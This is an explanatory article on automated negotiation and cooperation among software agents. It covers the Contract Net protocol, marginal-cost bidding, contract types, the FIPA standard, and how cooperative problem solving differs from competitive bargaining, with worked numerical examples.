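# Negotiation and cooperation among autonomous agents: classic models, mediators and their limits

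## What negotiation between software agents means

Automated negotiation is a branch of computer science that studies how programs reach agreements with one another, usually on behalf of people or organisations. Its applications include supply chains, vehicle routing and the assignment of Wi-Fi channels. A small sale can introduce most of the field's vocabulary. A workshop can make a batch of machine parts at a cost of 60, and the batch is worth 100 to a buyer. Each firm has a program negotiate for it.

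The two programs are *agents*, which means they decide for themselves what to do, within limits their designers or owners have set. The firm an agent acts for is its *principal*. Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001) stress in *Automated Negotiation* that an agent controls its own behaviour, which is why agents have to negotiate. The buyer's agent cannot order the workshop's agent to deliver, the way a program calls a subroutine. It has to make an offer that the other agent will accept.

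Suppose that only the price remains open. Price is then the single *issue*, or item that the parties have to settle. Each agent needs a way to compare prices, usually a *utility function*, which is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is for one party. If both firms care only about money, each firm's utility is its gain from the deal. At a price p the workshop gains p − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − p, so a price of 75 gives the workshop 15 and the buyer 25.

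If the talks fail, both firms get zero, and that pair of zeros is the *disagreement point*. A party's *reservation value* is the worst deal it would accept, which is a price of 60 for the workshop and 100 for the buyer. (Some authors instead state it as the utility of that price, which here is zero.) The *surplus* is the total gain that a deal creates over the disagreement point. Here it is (p − 60) + (100 − p) = 40 at any price p, so the price only determines how the firms divide it. These figures depend on the parties' alternatives. If another supplier offered the buyer the same parts for 90, the buyer would gain 10 without dealing with the workshop, so its reservation value would fall to 90 and the surplus from a deal with the workshop would fall to 30.

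A deal is *Pareto efficient* if no other deal would be better for one party without being worse for another. If price is the only issue, every price from 60 to 100 is Pareto efficient, even 61 or 99, because any change in price helps one side and costs the other the same amount. Adding a second issue, such as delivery time, can make some of these deals inefficient. Suppose the figures of 60 and 100 assume delivery in a month, and delivery within a week would cost the workshop another 5 in overtime but be worth another 12 to the buyer. A price of 80 with delivery in a month gives each side 20. A price of 88 with delivery in a week gives the workshop 23 and the buyer 24. The first deal is therefore not Pareto efficient, and two agents that negotiated only over price would never have found the second.

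Anyone who could see both utility functions would spot that trade at once, but the agents cannot, because each firm's costs and preferences are *private information*. The workshop knows that the batch costs it 60 and the buyer knows that the batch is worth 100 to it, but neither knows the other's figure. The workshop's agent might hold out for 105 and lose the sale, or settle for 65 and never learn that the buyer would have paid up to 100. The agents could also bluff. If the buyer's agent claimed that the batch was worth only 70 and the workshop's agent claimed that the parts cost 80 to make, no price would satisfy both claims, and the firms would lose a joint gain of 40.

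In practice, an agent rarely knows nothing about the other side's preferences. Mohammad (2025), in *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*, gives the example of a procurement manager who knows from earlier dealings that a supplier prefers large orders when the delivery date is late and smaller ones otherwise. Yet according to Mohammad, most recent research assumes that an agent knows either only its own preferences or everyone's. A utility function also need not be purely selfish. The manager may care about the supplier's profit because she will need supplies next year too, and Mohammad considers such concerns part of her own preferences.

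The parts example takes the numbers 60 and 100 as given, which is a large assumption for real principals. Jennings and colleagues observe that people find it extremely hard to define their preferences over outcomes consistently, let alone as numbers, except in easy cases such as buying a particular CD as cheaply as possible. In 2001, they also found virtually no work on how a user could instruct an agent to negotiate for them.

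### Protocol and strategy

A *protocol* is the public set of rules for a negotiation. It specifies who may say what and when, and what counts as agreement. A *strategy* is an agent's private way of choosing its moves within those rules. The two are easy to confuse because nobody writes down the rules in everyday haggling.

In the alternating offers protocol, the agents take turns making offers, and either may accept the other's latest offer or leave. Suppose the workshop's agent opens at 95 and comes down by 5 each time. The buyer's agent opens at 65, goes up by 5 each time, and accepts any price at least as good as the one it was about to offer. The offers run 95, 65, 90, 70, 85, 75, 80, and the buyer's agent accepts 80. If the buyer's agent goes up by only 1 each time while the workshop's agent still comes down by 5, they agree on 70, and the workshop's gain drops from 20 to 10. The protocol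 is the same in both runs, and only one agent's strategy differs. If both agents move by 1, they agree on 80 again, but only at the workshop's sixteenth offer, so a protocol with a deadline of ten rounds would end without a deal.

A different protocol calls for different strategies. Suppose the workshop's agent may name one price, which the buyer's agent can only accept or refuse. With no concessions to plan, the workshop's agent needs a good guess at the buyer's reservation value and must decide how much risk of refusal to take.

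Protocols and strategies account for two of the three topics into which Jennings and colleagues divide the field:

- *Negotiation protocols* cover the permitted participants, the states that a negotiation can be in (bidding open, bidding closed), the events that move it from one state to another, and the messages that each participant may send in each state.
- *Negotiation objects* are the issues on which the parties must agree, from a single price to a contract with hundreds of terms.
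- *Agents' decision making models* are the reasoning by which each participant chooses its moves, and so they produce its strategy.

Protocols differ in how far they let agents change the objects of negotiation. The most rigid protocols fix the whole contract, and agents can only accept or reject it. More commonly, an agent can respond with different values for the same issues. The most flexible protocols also let agents add or remove issues during the negotiation, as when a car salesman adds a year's free insurance to close a sale.

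Jennings and colleagues picture negotiation as a search through a space of possible agreements, with one dimension for each issue. Each agent would accept the agreements in some region of that space, and a deal is possible only where the regions overlap. In the parts example, price is the only issue, so the space is a line. The workshop would accept any price of 60 or more and the buyer any price of 100 or less, so their regions overlap between 60 and 100. If the batch were worth only 50 to the buyer, the regions would not overlap, and the right result would be no deal.

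How quickly the agents find the overlap depends a good deal on what they can tell each other. An agent that receives only a "no" cannot tell whether the price or the date was the problem, or whether its offer was close. A critique ("the price is fine, but delivery is too late") rules out a whole region of possible deals at once. A counter-proposal, such as 82 with delivery in two weeks, identifies a specific deal but leaves the other agent to infer the reasons for it. Some protocols also allow arguments, such as threats, promises of reward and appeals to the other side's interests. Unlike offers, arguments can change what the other agent is willing to accept, but they require extra work to build and to judge, including judging whether they are true.

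How much each of the three topics matters depends on the negotiation. In some auctions, the rules make it best for each bidder to bid up to its true reservation value, so a more sophisticated agent gains no advantage. Under alternating offers, the rules don't make any particular move best, and the agent with the better decision model gets the better deal, as the buyer did above by conceding more slowly.

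Researchers have put most of their effort into strategies for the alternating-offers protocol. Mohammad counts hundreds of them, many from a competition for negotiating agents held every year since 2010, and criticizes the protocol for still having no performance guarantees. The protocol also rewards stalling, because an agent that can use up the available time tends to win more concessions. In some evaluations, more than 75% of offers repeated earlier ones. Better strategies are unlikely to fix this, since stalling is a sensible response to the rules. Mohammad concludes that researchers should work more on the rules themselves.

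### From distributed artificial intelligence to bargaining

The first negotiating programs came out of distributed artificial intelligence, the study of problems that suit several machines better than one, and did not have principals with opposed interests. *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI* (Davis, 1980) describes the field's first workshop, which brought together 22 people in June 1980. A typical problem was a network of sensors spread over a wide area, in which each station covers its own patch and the stations together produce too much data for any central computer to process. Davis distinguished cooperation between "willing entities" from compromise between parties whose aims might clash.

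*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) specified the best-known design of that time, the Contract Net, in which one machine announces a task and others bid to do it. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) called this negotiation because information passes in both directions before any machine takes on a task. The machines do not haggle, however, and *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* (Durfee and Rosenschein) points out that no machine needs an incentive to work for another and no payment changes hands. The workshop and the buyer would be in the same position if they were two departments of one company. The company would gain 40 whatever price one department charged the other, so it would only have to decide whether to make the parts and on which machine.

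In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) named this outlook the "benevolent agent assumption" and dropped it. They had in mind agents such as an automated secretary that represents its owner's wishes when arranging a meeting with someone else's secretary, or robot vehicles from two allied armies that share only some goals. Their formal model uses a payoff matrix, a table that lists what each party gets from every combination of moves. The matrix comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They added communication by having each agent state the set of joint moves it would accept. Any move in every agent's set is a possible deal, and the agents' promises are binding.

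From then on, some researchers assumed that an agent does whatever is best for itself, and asked under what conditions such agents would still share work or tell the truth. Economists already had a theory of bargaining, which Mohammad traces to the mathematician John Nash in the mid-twentieth century. Computer scientists also asked whether an agent could compute its best strategy. Game theorists usually assume that a player can pick the best of all possible strategies, but the number of strategies and interactions to consider grows exponentially, and Jennings and colleagues note that finding the best one is in general computationally infeasible.

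The word "negotiation" is still used in both senses. Jennings and colleagues apply it to any process by which agents reach a mutually acceptable agreement, whether or not their interests conflict. But such conflict greatly affects what a designer can safely assume, especially about the agents' honesty.

### Three jobs called "mediator"

Many designs place a third party between the negotiating agents. Researchers call it a mediator but use the word for three different jobs.

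A mediator can coordinate agents that work for the same organisation. The Knowledge Science Institute's *The Mediator Research Program* describes a factory system, designed by Francisco Maturana and Douglas Norrie, in which every machine and every part is an agent. The mediator breaks a production task into subtasks and hands them to groups of agents that it has formed for the purpose.

A mediator can also propose deals that the parties remain free to refuse. Mohammad describes the "single text" procedure, in which the mediator puts one tentative agreement to all sides and revises it based on their responses. For the parts, it might first propose 80 and delivery in a month, then 88 and delivery in a week. This works only if both sides trust the mediator, so Mohammad prefers protocols without one.

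The last is to act in place of parties who delegate their decisions to it. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a mediator as an entity that may act on behalf of agents, but only those that agree to it. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) gives the example of several diners reserving tables at the same moment in restaurants with limited seating. Each can either book directly or let the mediator choose. The mediator can take account of where diners have booked directly, but it cannot change those bookings.

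## Sharing out tasks by announcement and bid in the Contract Net

In the Contract Net, a machine that has a task assigns it by exchanging a few messages with the machines that might do it. Smith designed the protocol for networks in which no machine has information about what all the others are doing, so none can look up which machine is free and suitable. The machine that has the task is its *manager*. It finds another machine, the *contractor*, to do the work, then monitors the work and uses the result. Each role applies only to a particular task, and a machine typically manages some tasks while it works on others.

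### From announcement to report

A manager begins with a *task announcement*, which it sends to every machine or only to some. The announcement has four main parts:

- The *eligibility specification* lists the conditions that a machine must meet in order to bid.
- The *task abstraction* describes the task briefly, so that machines can compare it with other tasks on offer.
- The *bid specification* lists the information that the manager wants in a bid.
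- The *expiration time* is the deadline for bids.

Smith's main example is a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic over a wide area. Some of its machines have sensors but little computing power, while others have computing power but no sensors. Machine 25, which has no sensors, needs other machines to detect signals and extract features from them. Its announcement gives the machine's position, limits bidding to machines in area A that have a sensor, and sets a deadline of 17:30 on 28 February 1979. Each bid must include the bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors.

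A machine with sensors may receive such announcements from several managers. It ranks them by distance, because a nearby manager is easier to communicate with, and waits in case a closer manager announces a task. Just before the nearest manager's deadline, it sends that manager a *bid*. Machine 42's bid to machine 25 gives its position and lists three sensors, S1 and S2 of one type and T1 of another. Machine 25 then picks a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable variety of sensors, and sends each an *award*. The award to machine 42 names only S1 and S2, so machine 42 supplies data from those two sensors.

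The contractor sends interim *reports* with partial results, then a final report that closes the contract. The manager can also end the contract early, in which case the contractor drops the task and any subcontracts it has made.

A contractor can subcontract by splitting its task and announcing the parts, which makes it the manager of each part. In Davis and Smith's traffic network, a monitor machine at the top contracts out the maps of separate areas. Each area contractor then contracts out the job of grouping related signals, and each group contractor announces signal tasks like the one above. Machine 25 is therefore a contractor to an area machine and a manager to machine 42. The results go back up the same chain until the monitor has a map of the whole region.

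Managers also use the bids to find out what equipment is available. The monitor has information on which machines could map an area but not on where they are, so it requests positions from bidders and draws the area boundaries once it has them. The same program can therefore set up networks with different numbers and positions of machines. If a contractor fails later, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again.

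If an announcement brings no bids, the manager can ask for an immediate reply from machines that are busy, ineligible or rank other tasks higher. If all of them are busy, it makes sense to wait, and if all of them are ineligible, the manager may have to loosen its eligibility conditions. When the whole network is overloaded, an idle machine can instead announce that it is free, and a manager with a suitable task sends it an award.

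### Mutual selection

Smith considers this exchange a negotiation because information flows both ways, the process is local and has no central controller, each side judges what it receives by its own criteria, and a contract requires each side to choose the other. In the traffic network, sensor machines select managers by proximity, while managers select sensor machines for good coverage and a mix of sensor types. The two sides can use different criteria, and neither needs access to the other's.

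Davis and Smith compare this with how ordinary programs pass work around. When a program calls a subroutine, the programmer has already decided which code will run. Some AI languages of the 1970s let the calling program pick from several procedures that matched its goal, but the procedures had no part in the choice. When idle machines take jobs from a shared list, only the machines choose. In the Contract Net both sides choose, and either can wait for something better if nothing on offer is good enough.

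However, the machines negotiate only over who does a task. The manager defines the task before announcing it, and Davis and Smith left negotiation over "what is to be done" for later work.

### How good choices add up to a poor allocation

A small example shows what can go wrong when each award is a separate decision. Two machines have to do two tasks, one each, at these costs:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
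|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 4 | 5 |
| Machine B | 5 | 12 |

Suppose the manager announces task 1 first. Machine A bids 4, machine B bids 5, and A wins. When the manager announces task 2, only B is free, and it does the task for 12, bringing the total to 16. If B had done task 1 for 5 and A had done task 2 for 5, the total would have been 10. The manager chose the lowest bid both times, and it would have reached the best allocation if it had announced task 2 first.

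Announcing both tasks at once does not remove the problem. Davis and Smith imagine two managers that receive bids from the same two machines, X and Y. The first manager rates X at 0.9 and Y at 0.8, while the second rates X at 0.8 and Y at only 0.2. Both managers would choose X, though it may make more sense for the first to settle for Y, which it rates almost as highly.

To avoid such cases, managers would have to exchange a great deal of information before every award, and the delays could outweigh the gains from better matches. They still could not plan for tasks not yet announced. Davis and Smith therefore aimed for appropriate matches instead of the best ones. They reported that poor matches had not seriously hurt overall performance in a small set of experiments. This is limited reassurance because the damage depends on the costs involved. In the two-machine example, the poor allocation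 costs 60% more than the best one.

### Bidding by marginal cost

Smith's protocol leaves it to the designer to decide how machines should compare tasks and bids. Sandholm (1993) supplied a general rule, which is that an agent should bid its *marginal cost*, the amount that a task would add to the cost of everything it already has to do. Let f(S) be the lowest cost at which an agent can carry out a set of tasks S, and let C be the set it currently has. Taking on an extra set T then costs the agent

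c_add(T) = f(C ∪ T) − f(C),

and handing over a set T that it already has saves it

c_rem(T) = f(C) − f(C without T).

A contract is worthwhile whenever the contractor's c_add is lower than the manager's c_rem. Any price between the two leaves both agents better off.

For example, suppose that either machine can take both tasks if it pays 4 for overtime. Machine A again wins task 1 with a bid of 4. Doing both tasks would cost it 4 + 5 + 4 = 13, so its marginal cost for task 2 is 13 − 4 = 9. This beats B's 12, so A wins task 2 as well, and the total cost is 13 instead of 16. Machine A can then announce task 1 itself. Without that task its cost would fall from 13 to 5, so it would pay up to 8 for another machine to do it. Machine B is idle and can do it for 5, so they trade, and the total falls to 10.

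Sandholm built this rule into TRACONET, a system in which the dispatch centres of different delivery companies exchange deliveries. Each centre's agent first plans its own routes. It then offers other centres some of the deliveries that end in their areas, and the two agents in each contract split the gain equally. Sandholm tested the system on a week of real data from five centres in Finland, three owned by one company and two by another. The exchanges cut transport costs considerably, but the starting routes came from a quick heuristic, so better planning within each centre might have reduced the savings.

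Marginal costs are hard to calculate. Finding the cheapest set of routes takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so Sandholm's agents used approximations. An agent's marginal cost can also depend on earlier bids that are still undecided. While machine A waits to hear whether it has won task 1, it doesn't know whether task 2 will cost it 5 (if it loses task 1) or 9 (if it wins). A bid of 9 covers the cost either way but is more likely to lose the contract, while a bid of 5 leaves A paid 4 too little if it wins both tasks.

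In Sandholm's runs, when agents could have several bids open at once and priced each without regard to the others, their costs fell in fewer rounds of decisions, but an agent sometimes had to accept an award that lost it money. When each agent could have only one announcement and one bid open at a time, its costs never rose but took more rounds to fall.

### Clusters, swaps and contracts among several agents

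Marginal-cost bidding does not always find the best allocation. Suppose overtime costs 8 instead of 4. Machine A's marginal cost for task 2 is now 13, so B wins it with a bid of 12, and the total cost is back at 16. No transfer of a single task would lower this total. B would pay at most 12 to get rid of task 2, but A would charge at least 13 to take it. A would pay at most 4 to get rid of task 1, but B would charge 13.

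The two machines can lower their total cost through a *swap*, in which each hands a task to the other in the same contract. A's cost rises from 4 to 5 and B's falls from 12 to 5, so the total falls from 16 to 10. If B pays A 4, each ends up 3 better off.

Other dead ends require *cluster contracts*, which transfer several tasks together. Suppose a company's truck makes a trip costing 100 to a distant town, plus 2 for each of two deliveries there. Giving away one delivery saves only 2, because the truck still has to make the trip. Giving away both saves 104. A second company has a truck nearby that could make the detour for 20, plus 2 per delivery. It would refuse one delivery for a payment of 2 but accept both for 60. Sandholm's system already grouped some deliveries for this reason, using rules of thumb to choose which ones.

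Sometimes no two agents can lower their joint cost by swapping tasks, but a larger group can. For example, three machines in a circle might each have room for only one task. Each machine's current task costs it 5, the next machine's task would cost it 1, and the remaining task would cost it 12. If any two swap, their joint cost rises from 10 to 13, because one gets a task that costs 1 and the other gets one that costs 12. Under a *multi-agent contract*, each machine takes the next one's task at the same time, and the total cost falls from 15 to 3.

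Researchers have proved that each of the four contract types, counting the transfer of a single task, avoids some dead ends in which the others get stuck. Agents can still get stuck when all four are available. But if a single contract may combine clusters, swaps and any number of agents, the agents will eventually reach the best allocation, even if each accepts only contracts that benefit it. Such a contract can turn any allocation into any other, so whenever the current allocation is not the best, some contract will lower the total cost and save enough to compensate every agent whose own cost rises. Each contract lowers the total and there are only finitely many allocations, so the process must end, and it can end only at the best one.

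The guarantee is of limited practical use because the agents may need an enormous number of contracts to reach the guaranteed outcome, and may have to search through a vast number of possible contracts to find each one. Moving tasks one at a time takes at most one move per task if the agents accept temporary losses. If each move must be profitable on its own, there may be no suitable sequence of moves, or the length of the shortest one may grow exponentially with the number of tasks to move. Limiting the number of agents in each deal can have a similar effect. In some cases, a single deal among k agents achieves what would take exponentially many deals among at most k − 1 agents, and no sequence of deals among at most k − 2 agents could achieve it.

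*K-Swaps* describes a method for agents that share a goal. The method finds every exchange of a general kind, involving several tasks and several agents, that would reduce the team's cost. Each agent typically has to send the others only a small part of its calculations. In tests, these exchanges significantly improved allocations from several existing methods.

### Breaking a commitment for a penalty

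In Smith's design a bid is binding. A machine may have several bids open, and if it wins more than one contract, it does the tasks in the order the awards arrived, so a minor task can delay an important one. Smith considered letting machines refuse awards, but this would have required at least one extra message per contract.

For agents that work for themselves, binding bids also rule out some useful changes of plan. Suppose a contractor expects to gain 3 from a contract, then receives an offer from which it would gain 9, and cannot do both jobs. If it leaves, replacing it costs the first manager 2. Leaving would create a joint gain of 9 − 3 − 2 = 4, but a binding contract forbids it. If the contractor could leave for free, however, it would also leave for an offer worth 4, gaining 1 for itself while costing the manager 2, a joint loss of 1.

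In a 1995 extension of the Contract Net, the agents agree in advance on a penalty for breaking the contract. The contractor in the example expects to gain 3 from its current contract. With a penalty of 2, it leaves for the offer worth 9 but stays when the offer is worth only 4, and the manager loses nothing in either case. A penalty of 7 would be too high, because the contractor would then gain only 2 by leaving for the offer worth 9. The penalty should therefore equal the manager's loss, which the agents may find hard to estimate when they sign.

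### Honest bids and the cost of messages

Smith's managers treat every bid as accurate. If machine 42 listed a sensor it did not have, machine 25 would accept the claim. This assumption is reasonable if one designer has built all the machines for one job, because no machine gains by winning a task.

When agents pay each other for tasks, they have a reason to misstate their costs, especially if they belong to rival companies. In the example with overtime at 4, machine A would pay up to 8 for someone to take task 1, and B's true cost is 5. If they split the difference, the price is 6.50 and B gains 1.50. If B bids 7 instead, the price rises to 7.50 and B gains 2.50. If it bids 8.50, there is no contract and the total stays at 13. A can likewise gain by understating what it would pay. Some rules make an honest bid the most profitable one, as a later section explains, but splitting the difference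 does not. In the Finnish test, the agents bid their estimated costs because Sandholm programmed them to, and real competitors might have captured less of the savings.

The other drawback of the Contract Net is message traffic. Suppose a manager seeks one contractor among ten machines, and six of them bid. On a broadcast network this takes nine messages: one announcement, six bids, one award and one report. If the manager has to send the announcement to each machine separately, the total rises to eighteen. The machines also have to read and rank the announcements, including those for tasks they will not win.

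Smith designed much of the protocol to limit this burden. Eligibility conditions keep unsuitable machines from bidding, and the bid specification keeps bids short. Only idle machines bid, and each submits at most one bid at a time. A manager that already knows the right machine can skip the bidding and send that machine a *directed contract*, which it may accept or refuse. Davis and Smith add that tasks should be large enough to justify the exchange, which rules out simple arithmetic.

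In TRACONET, some agents received announcements faster than they could process them, and the more bids an agent had open, the longer it took to consider the next announcement. Sandholm solved this by having agents ignore announcements older than a set limit. The same bidding pattern spread to factories, where machines bid for production jobs.

### The FIPA standard and later protocols

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an international standards body, turned the Contract Net into a standard for agents from different developers. FIPA (2002) keeps most of the original sequence. A manager issues a call for proposals with a deadline, and other agents reply with proposals that bind them if the manager accepts. The manager may choose one agent, several or none, and each chosen agent reports the result or a failure. Proposals often state a price, but the manager may instead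 look for the earliest completion time or a fair distribution of work.

The FIPA standard adds explicit refusals and rejections, so an agent that does not want the task has to decline it, and a losing bidder learns that it has lost. Sandholm had already added messages to losing bidders, because an agent can price its next bid more accurately once it knows that an earlier one no longer binds it. These additions increase the number of messages. With ten agents and six proposals, the FIPA version needs 27: ten calls, ten replies, six acceptances or rejections and one final report. FIPA also rejects late bids automatically, whereas Smith let managers consider them.

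FIPA leaves some difficult matters to developers, including negotiations nested inside others, such as Smith's subcontracts. In an iterated version of the standard, the manager can ask for revised proposals, which makes the process more like bargaining. JADE, a Java platform for agents, has a component called *ContractNetInitiator* that handles the manager's side of both versions. The programmer supplies the code that responds to each kind of message.

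More recent protocols for language-model agents keep less of the design. In the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, each agent publishes a card that describes its skills. Another agent reads the card and sends a task directly to the agent that published it, which can reject the task or carry it out and return the results. This resembles Smith's directed contract. The protocol does not include a round of competing bids, so developers who want one have to build it on top.

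## Cooperative problem solving and how it differs from bargaining

The Contract Net settles which machine does each task, but agents with a shared goal must also handle cases where one agent's result changes what another should do next, or where a joint plan fails halfway through. Durfee, Lesser and Corkill (1989), in *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving*, define the field as the study of how loosely connected problem solvers can together solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Durfee, in *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning*, adds that wanting to work together is different from knowing how to. Researchers in this field usually assume that the agents want to cooperate, since one designer has built them for a common purpose, and study how they can do so.

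Some problems need little coordination between agents. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of discs must be moved from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing any disc on a smaller one. The puzzle splits into smaller puzzles of the same kind, because the smaller discs must be moved out of the way before the largest can move, then stacked on top of it again. If the solution takes n moves and there are b options at each step, a single agent that searches blindly may have to examine bⁿ sequences. With one agent for each small puzzle and no message delays, Durfee calculates that the time needed grows only with the logarithm of n. Few real problems divide this neatly, because the solution to one part usually affects the others.

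### Exchanging tentative results

In 1981 Victor Lesser and Daniel Corkill proposed that agents share results before they are sure of them. In this approach, which they called "functionally accurate, cooperative," the system should reach an acceptable answer even though each agent often works from incomplete or mistaken information.

Suppose stations A and B watch neighbouring areas for vehicles. A's signals fit two tracks, one of which is probably an echo. One track crosses into B's area at the northern end of the border and the other at the southern end. A minute later, B picks up a signal near the northern end that is too weak to count as a vehicle by itself. Neither station can tell from its own data which track is real. If A sends both tentative tracks, B finds that its weak signal continues the northern one and sends back the longer track. A can then drop the southern track as the likely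 echo. The stations exchanged a few short hypotheses, one of them probably wrong, instead of all their raw data.

Tentative results can also do harm. If A had sent only the echo, B might have spent time searching the southern end for a vehicle that did not exist. Durfee and Rosenschein warn that agents with a common goal can still flood each other with unnecessary information or distract each other into unimportant work.

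### Fitting plans together

Durfee and Lesser developed *partial global planning* to reduce this waste. Agents exchange summaries of their plans as well as their results. Each agent first plans its own work, then tells the others what it is trying to find, in what order and by when. When an agent sees that its plan and another's serve a larger goal, it combines them into a partial global plan, which covers only the agents and tasks involved. It then looks for a better order of work and changes its own part, assuming the others will make compatible changes.

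Suppose station B has three batches of signals to process, each taking ten minutes, and plans to work from south to north. In that order, B would finish its northern batch after thirty minutes. Station A's summary shows that in ten minutes A will finish a track leading to B's northern end. If B starts in the north instead, the continuation of that track will also be ready after ten minutes. If both stations cover the same strip along their border, one can leave it to the other.

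No agent needs a plan for the whole network, and agents may temporarily have inconsistent information about each other's plans. If B's first batch takes eleven minutes instead of ten, announcing the delay could take more work than it saves, so agents report only larger departures from plan. Researchers tested such methods in the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, a simulated sensor network. They usually measured how long the network took to produce a correct account of the vehicles' movements despite lost messages, noisy data and the failure of some agents.

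The original version was tied to that kind of task. *Coordinated Negotiated Search* (Lesser, 1995) describes a general successor that keeps coordination separate from each agent's own scheduling program. The coordination part adds constraints, and the scheduler works out the rest of the schedule. For example, when several agents have committed to the same task, the coordination part has all but one withdraw. This separation lets developers improve existing software without replacing it.

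### Joint intentions and shared plans

A timetable does not specify what an agent owes its partners when circumstances change. Suppose two robots have agreed to carry a bench to a storeroom, and one learns by radio that the storeroom is locked. If each robot intends only to do its own half of the job, the one that knows about the lock can drop the goal and leave while its partner waits beside the bench.

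In Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's theory of *joint intentions*, from about 1990, members of a team keep their goal until they mutually believe that they have achieved it, that they cannot achieve it, or that the reason for it has gone. Mutual belief means that each member believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. A member who finds out privately that the goal is hopeless therefore takes on the goal of telling the others. This gives designers a definite rule for when team members must communicate, but because messages can get lost, real agents have to settle for less than perfect mutual belief.

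Jennings treats such rules more generally, basing coordination on *commitments*, which are pledges to follow a course of action, and *conventions*, which are ways of monitoring those pledges as circumstances change. Telling one's partners before giving up is one convention. A designer could choose a looser one where messages take a lot of resources, or a stricter one where a missing partner would cause an accident.

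Grosz and Kraus (1996) developed a formal account of *shared plans*, which grew out of work on how people collaborate in conversation. They argue that a team's plan consists of more than its members' individual plans. For example, an agent that machines parts and another that packs them may each have a workable plan, but the plans conflict if both need the workshop's only crane at noon. In a shared plan, each agent also intends the other's work to succeed, so the packing agent has a reason to use the crane an hour later or offer help.

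A shared plan can begin with large gaps. The two agents may agree to finish an order today before they have settled who will do what, then fill in the steps together. Grosz and Kraus conclude that designers have to build in the capacity for collaboration from the start. Lesser's separate coordination module seems to conflict with this, but it has an easier job because a designer has already described the structure of the tasks it fits together. Grosz and Kraus's agents have to work out that structure between them.

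### Four stages, from recognition to action

Wooldridge and Jennings, in *The Cooperative Problem-Solving Process*, looked for the steps common to existing systems, including the Contract Net and partial global planning, and arrived at four:

1. *Recognition:* an agent sees that working with others could help it reach one of its goals.
2. *Team formation:* it asks for their help.
3. *Plan formation:* the new team tries to agree on a joint plan.
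4. *Execution:* the members carry out the parts they have agreed on.

Lesser describes an airport scheduling system in which each agent has its own gates, fuel trucks and baggage handlers, and its own list of flights to serve. An agent about to run short of fuel trucks recognises that another may have one to spare, asks for it, agrees on a time and takes delivery. The agents also send each other forecasts of their needs, so a truck is more likely to be free when another agent wants to borrow it. If no schedule can satisfy everyone, they negotiate over which local requirements to relax.

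Any stage can fail. There may be no agent willing to help, the team may find no plan that all its members accept, or a truck may break down on the way. Wooldridge and Jennings insist that a theory of cooperation must allow for such failures, because they do not assume that agents are helpful by nature. An agent joins only if it chooses to, so their stages can describe rival companies that decide to work together as well as machines with one owner.

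They also argue that cooperation depends on the agents' goals and cannot be inferred from their movements. When people in a park run to the only tree to escape a sudden downpour, each is only trying to stay dry. Dancers whose choreography has them meet at the same tree make the same movements, but they are cooperating.

Wooldridge and Jennings wrote their theory in a formal logic of beliefs, goals and actions. They considered game theory useful for analysis but poor for engineering, because it is difficult to assign utilities and compute the best action. Their own logic is also limited as an engineering tool, since no program can run it directly. They therefore offer it as a specification from which developers can derive data structures and algorithms.

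### What changes when agents compete

Durfee and Rosenschein set out the contrast with self-interested agents in 1994. They called the cooperative side "distributed problem solving" and used "multi-agent systems" in an older, narrow sense for the study of agents that each maximise their own payoff. Competitive bargaining belongs to the latter. The main differences are these:

| | Cooperative problem solving | Competitive bargaining |
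|---|---|---|
| What the designer controls | The agents, including their goals and their honesty | The rules and incentives, but not the agents' preferences |
| What the designer cannot control | The environment, such as new tasks, delays and breakdowns | Who takes part and what they want |
| What counts as success | Good performance on an outside task, such as tracking vehicles quickly | Good conduct among the agents, such as truthful reports or fair access to resources |
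| Whether an agent gains by misreporting | No, if it values only the common result | Often, unless the rules prevent it |

As an example of the last row, suppose one machine can do a job for 4 and its nearest rival can do it for 5. If one company owns both machines, the first should report 4. Reporting 6 would send the job to the other machine and cost the company an extra 1. Reporting 4.99 would still win the job but wouldn't benefit the company, because any payment between the two machines stays within it.

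Suppose instead that the machines belong to different firms, and the job goes to the lowest bidder at the price it bid. If the first machine honestly bids its cost of 4, it wins but makes no profit. If it knows that its rival will bid 5, it should bid just under 5 and make a profit of almost 1. The cheaper machine still does the work, so this misreport wastes nothing and only moves money from the customer to the machine's owner.

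When the first machine doesn't know the rival's bid, its more profitable bid can be wasteful. Suppose the rival bids its true cost, which is equally likely to be 4.50 or 5.50. If the first machine bids just under 4.50, it always wins and earns about 0.50. If it bids just under 5.50, it wins half the time and earns about 1.50 when it does, for an average of 0.75. The higher bid is more profitable, but half the time the job goes to the rival at a cost of 4.50, when the first machine could have done it for 4.

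Agents with a common owner may still report dishonestly. If the company rewards each department for the work its machine wins, its agents have a reason to distort their bids. The designer has to ensure that the agents aim to minimize the company's total cost rather than maximize their own share of the work.

Durfee and Rosenschein found no sharp line between cooperative problem solving and bargaining. Organisers of a competition, for example, share the goal of holding it but disagree about who should win. They also cite Katia Sycara's program PERSUADER, in which agents represent opposing sides in a labour dispute. Both sides want a contract, but they rank the possible contracts very differently. Whether the agents have a single designer is not a clear test either, because a designer may fix every detail of the agents or only a few laws that all of them must obey.

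An observer could not tell cooperative problem solvers from bargaining agents by their behaviour, because well-meaning agents get in each other's way and selfish agents sometimes help each other. Durfee and Rosenschein suggest that the difference may lie in the questions researchers ask. Researchers working on partial global planning asked how well agents coordinate when messages arrive late or not at all. Ephrati and Rosenschein studied a similar planning problem but ignored message failures and asked whether insincere agents could manipulate the joint plan. A designer may need both approaches, using incentive theory to make honest reporting worthwhile and then cooperative methods that rely on those reports.

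### Creating value and dividing it

Many negotiations combine cooperation and competition, because self-interested parties can often gain a good deal by working together. In their 1965 book on labour negotiations, written before the first negotiating programs, Richard Walton and Robert McKersie distinguished *distributive* bargaining, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, from *integrative* bargaining, in which the sides look for solutions that benefit both.

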